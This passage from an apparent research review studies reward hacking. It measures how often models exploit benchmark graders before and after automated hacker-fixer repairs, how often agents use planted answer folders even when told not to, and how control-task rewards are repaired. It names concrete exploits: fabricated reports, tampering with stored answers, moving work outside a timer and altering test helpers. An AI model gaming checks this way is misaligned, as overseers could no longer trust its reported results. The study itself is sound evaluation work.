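The rate also depends on the attacker. With the code visible, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded against the same final graders in 49.3 percent of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.2 percent.

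### SETA and KernelBench

The same experiment on two other benchmarks gave these results for Opus 5:

| Benchmark | Measure | Original | Isolated | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETA (155 tasks) | Attacks without hints | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Attacks with the code visible | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| | Honest success | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | Attacks without hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
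| | Attacks with the code visible | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| | Honest success | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |

SETA consists of automatically generated terminal tasks, many with shallow tests, such as checking that a report exists. Isolation helps less on these tasks because an agent can submit a fabricated report without touching the grader. Honest success also fell further on SETA, by eight points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

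On KernelBench, Opus 5 failed in all 159 attempts without hints, but when it could read the code of the same graders, it succeeded four times out of five. The earlier zeros of Zhong and colleagues on this benchmark also came from attackers who could not see the code, so they may hide a similar gap. (Known exploits failed every time too, but the descriptions came from preliminary runs of the same repair method, so that test was not entirely fresh.)

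A repair loop can stop too early, as it did on a KernelBench task to compute the average of a large array. Five successive repairs blocked tampering with stored answers, skipping the work while the timer was running, and reusing an earlier result. The hacker's next three attempts failed, and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 5 then found a way to do the work where the timer did not measure it.

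It is unclear which rate better predicts what would happen in training. A policy usually cannot read its grader's code, but it gets many rewarded attempts and may learn by trial and error what an attacker learns from the code. Neither hacker-fixer study trained a policy on the repaired graders, so they test new searchers but not new policies or longer training. Zeng and colleagues leave such training to future work.

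### One repair against a stored set of attacks

A simpler method would be to collect many attacks first and repair the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the isolated Terminal Bench graders, with up to 15 successful attacks per task. The figures for attacks are for Opus 5 with the code visible:

| Method | Attack success | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| One repair, with the three checks | 83.3% | 93.8% |
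| One repair, without the checks | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full loop, after 2 rounds | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Full loop, after 15 rounds | 63.1% | 91.2% |

A stored set of attacks cannot cover defences that have not been written yet. In a task about fixing a bug in an astronomy library, the single repair added new tests, but they relied on a helper function that submitted code could alter. The loop attacked its own new tests, found this weakness and removed it. When Opus 5 could see the code, it succeeded in all three attempts against the single repair and in none against the loop's final version.

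The full loop cost about $153 in model calls for the whole set of tasks, and the single repairs cost about $25, so part of the difference in results may come from the extra computing.

The three checks also matter in the full loop. Without them, honest success fell to 71.2 percent, with most of the loss occurring by round 2. The attack success rate was also lower, at 57.5 percent, as expected from graders that reject more of everything. Removing only one check did much less harm, with honest success between 87.6 and 93.5 percent, so the remaining checks seem to compensate for the missing one.

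### What three failed attempts establish

Before the repairs, Opus 5 exploited 295 of the 310 tasks in the three benchmarks at least once without hints. Afterwards, 201 of those 295 (68 percent) withstood three more attempts.

Three failed attempts to exploit a grader provide very little evidence about a single task. If the attempts are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the exploit success rate is 63 percent. A grader that can be exploited on one attempt in five has about an even chance of withstanding three attempts, and one that can be exploited on one attempt in a hundred has a 97 percent chance. In the training runs of Lu and colleagues, described in the section on repair during training, each task was attempted about 160 times. Over that many attempts, a loophole that works one time in a hundred would have an 80 percent chance of being rewarded at least once, and training could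 then make it more common.

According to the published counts, Opus 5 exploited 295 of the 310 tasks in its first three attempts and failed to exploit the other 15. After the repairs it exploited 96 tasks, at most 94 of which can be among the original 295. It therefore exploited at least two of the 15 tasks it had failed to exploit before. Either the first attempts missed a loophole, or a repair introduced one.

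### Planting loopholes to measure what a search misses

All of these rates exclude loopholes that no attacker found. Planting loopholes on purpose is one way to estimate how many a search misses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted them in text games by adding a simulated file system containing, for example, a hidden solution or a bug in the rules. A program records every use of a planted loophole, so the measurement does not depend on a judge.

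Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the idea to 89 terminal tasks. They left the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, with a note explaining what the files were for. Agents received one of several instructions:

| Agent's model | No warning | General warning about vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
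| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent used the folder. Even without a warning, all three models left an open loophole unused in more than half of their runs. The absence of cheating in ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that a grader is sound, which is a good reason to tell the attacker to cheat. The number of attempts matters too, because in a word-guessing game where models remembered earlier games, they often played several before first using the hidden solution.

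Every exploit use that the program records is real, but the program can detect only planted exploits. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni therefore call their method sound but not complete, and treat the rates as lower bounds.

Both studies measure how often models cheat and do not test a repair loop, but a designer could also use planted loopholes to test one. Suppose the designer plants ten loopholes, and the search finds eight of them and 12 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the search finds about 80 percent of each, so there were about 15 unplanted loopholes and about three remain.

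The assumption that loopholes are equally hard to find is doubtful, because a folder full of answers is probably easier to find than a subtle fault in a timer. Results for one type of loophole also may not carry over to another. Four of the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in a benchmark with contradictory tests, but on at most 2 percent in another benchmark. The models' order on both benchmarks differed from their order on the planted files. A designer would need to plant several types of loophole and report the share found for each.

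### No equivalent figure for control tasks

For control tasks, no published study appears to report how often a new search finds counterexamples to a reward after a repair guided by S-TaLiRo, Breach or a similar tool.

Falsification studies usually report how many systems they found violations in and how quickly. For example, *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports violations in 33 of 37 test cases. These figures measure how well the search finds violations and don't involve any repair.

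Studies that repair something often test the result with the same search that guided the repair, as Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta did. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019) treats a policy as probably correct once about a million trials of its own falsifier have found no counterexample. The closest design is in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement* (2023), which proposes alternating a Bayesian search for counterexamples with learning a new reward. That loop also ends when its own safety measure is satisfied, though the paper recommends separate formal verification afterwards. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) looks at both the starting states where the controller already worked and those where the repair made it work, which resembles a regression set with good and bad cases.

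The nearest numbers come from the ship-steering study of Müller and colleagues. Its journal version, with ten training runs per method, includes a harder test made up of scenarios that falsifiers generated during training. The table shows how often agents followed the traffic rules when they met another ship:

| Training scenarios | Random test | Falsifier-generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 36% |
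| Falsifying (three search methods) | 89–90% | 72–73% |

For the agents trained on falsifying scenarios, the harder test raised the violation rate from about 10 to 28 percent. These agents complied better than the others but reached their destination much less often, in only about 45 percent of the random scenarios compared with 75 percent. The reward never changed, so these results don't measure how often a repaired reward fails. The scenarios also aren't strictly fresh, because they come from the training pools and the falsifiers targeted earlier versions of the policies. A new search against the finished policies would presumably find more violations.

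In small systems, a proof can replace a fresh search for counterexamples. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair a controller until an analysis of every state it could reach proves it safe. One controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, which limits its failure rate on such runs to about 0.3 percent. The analysis still flagged a possible violation after three steps. This may have been a rare failure or a false alarm, since the analysis deliberately overestimates where the car can go. The controller passed after changes to 39 small regions of its input space. So far, the method works only for systems with few dimensions.

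Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned controllers for adaptive cruise control with STLGym, a tool that builds rewards from temporal-logic formulas. Every resulting controller was unsafe in at least one test run. This result comes closer to testing a changed reward, but it is based on sampled runs, not a new search for loopholes.

The missing experiment could be done with existing tools. A researcher could repair a reward with S-TaLiRo, freeze it, train several new policies on it, and then use Breach to search for runs that have a high return but violate a requirement. The researcher would report the share of searches that find such a run, state the number of simulations and the length of training, and give the same figure for the original reward. Training the new policies would take most of the computing time.
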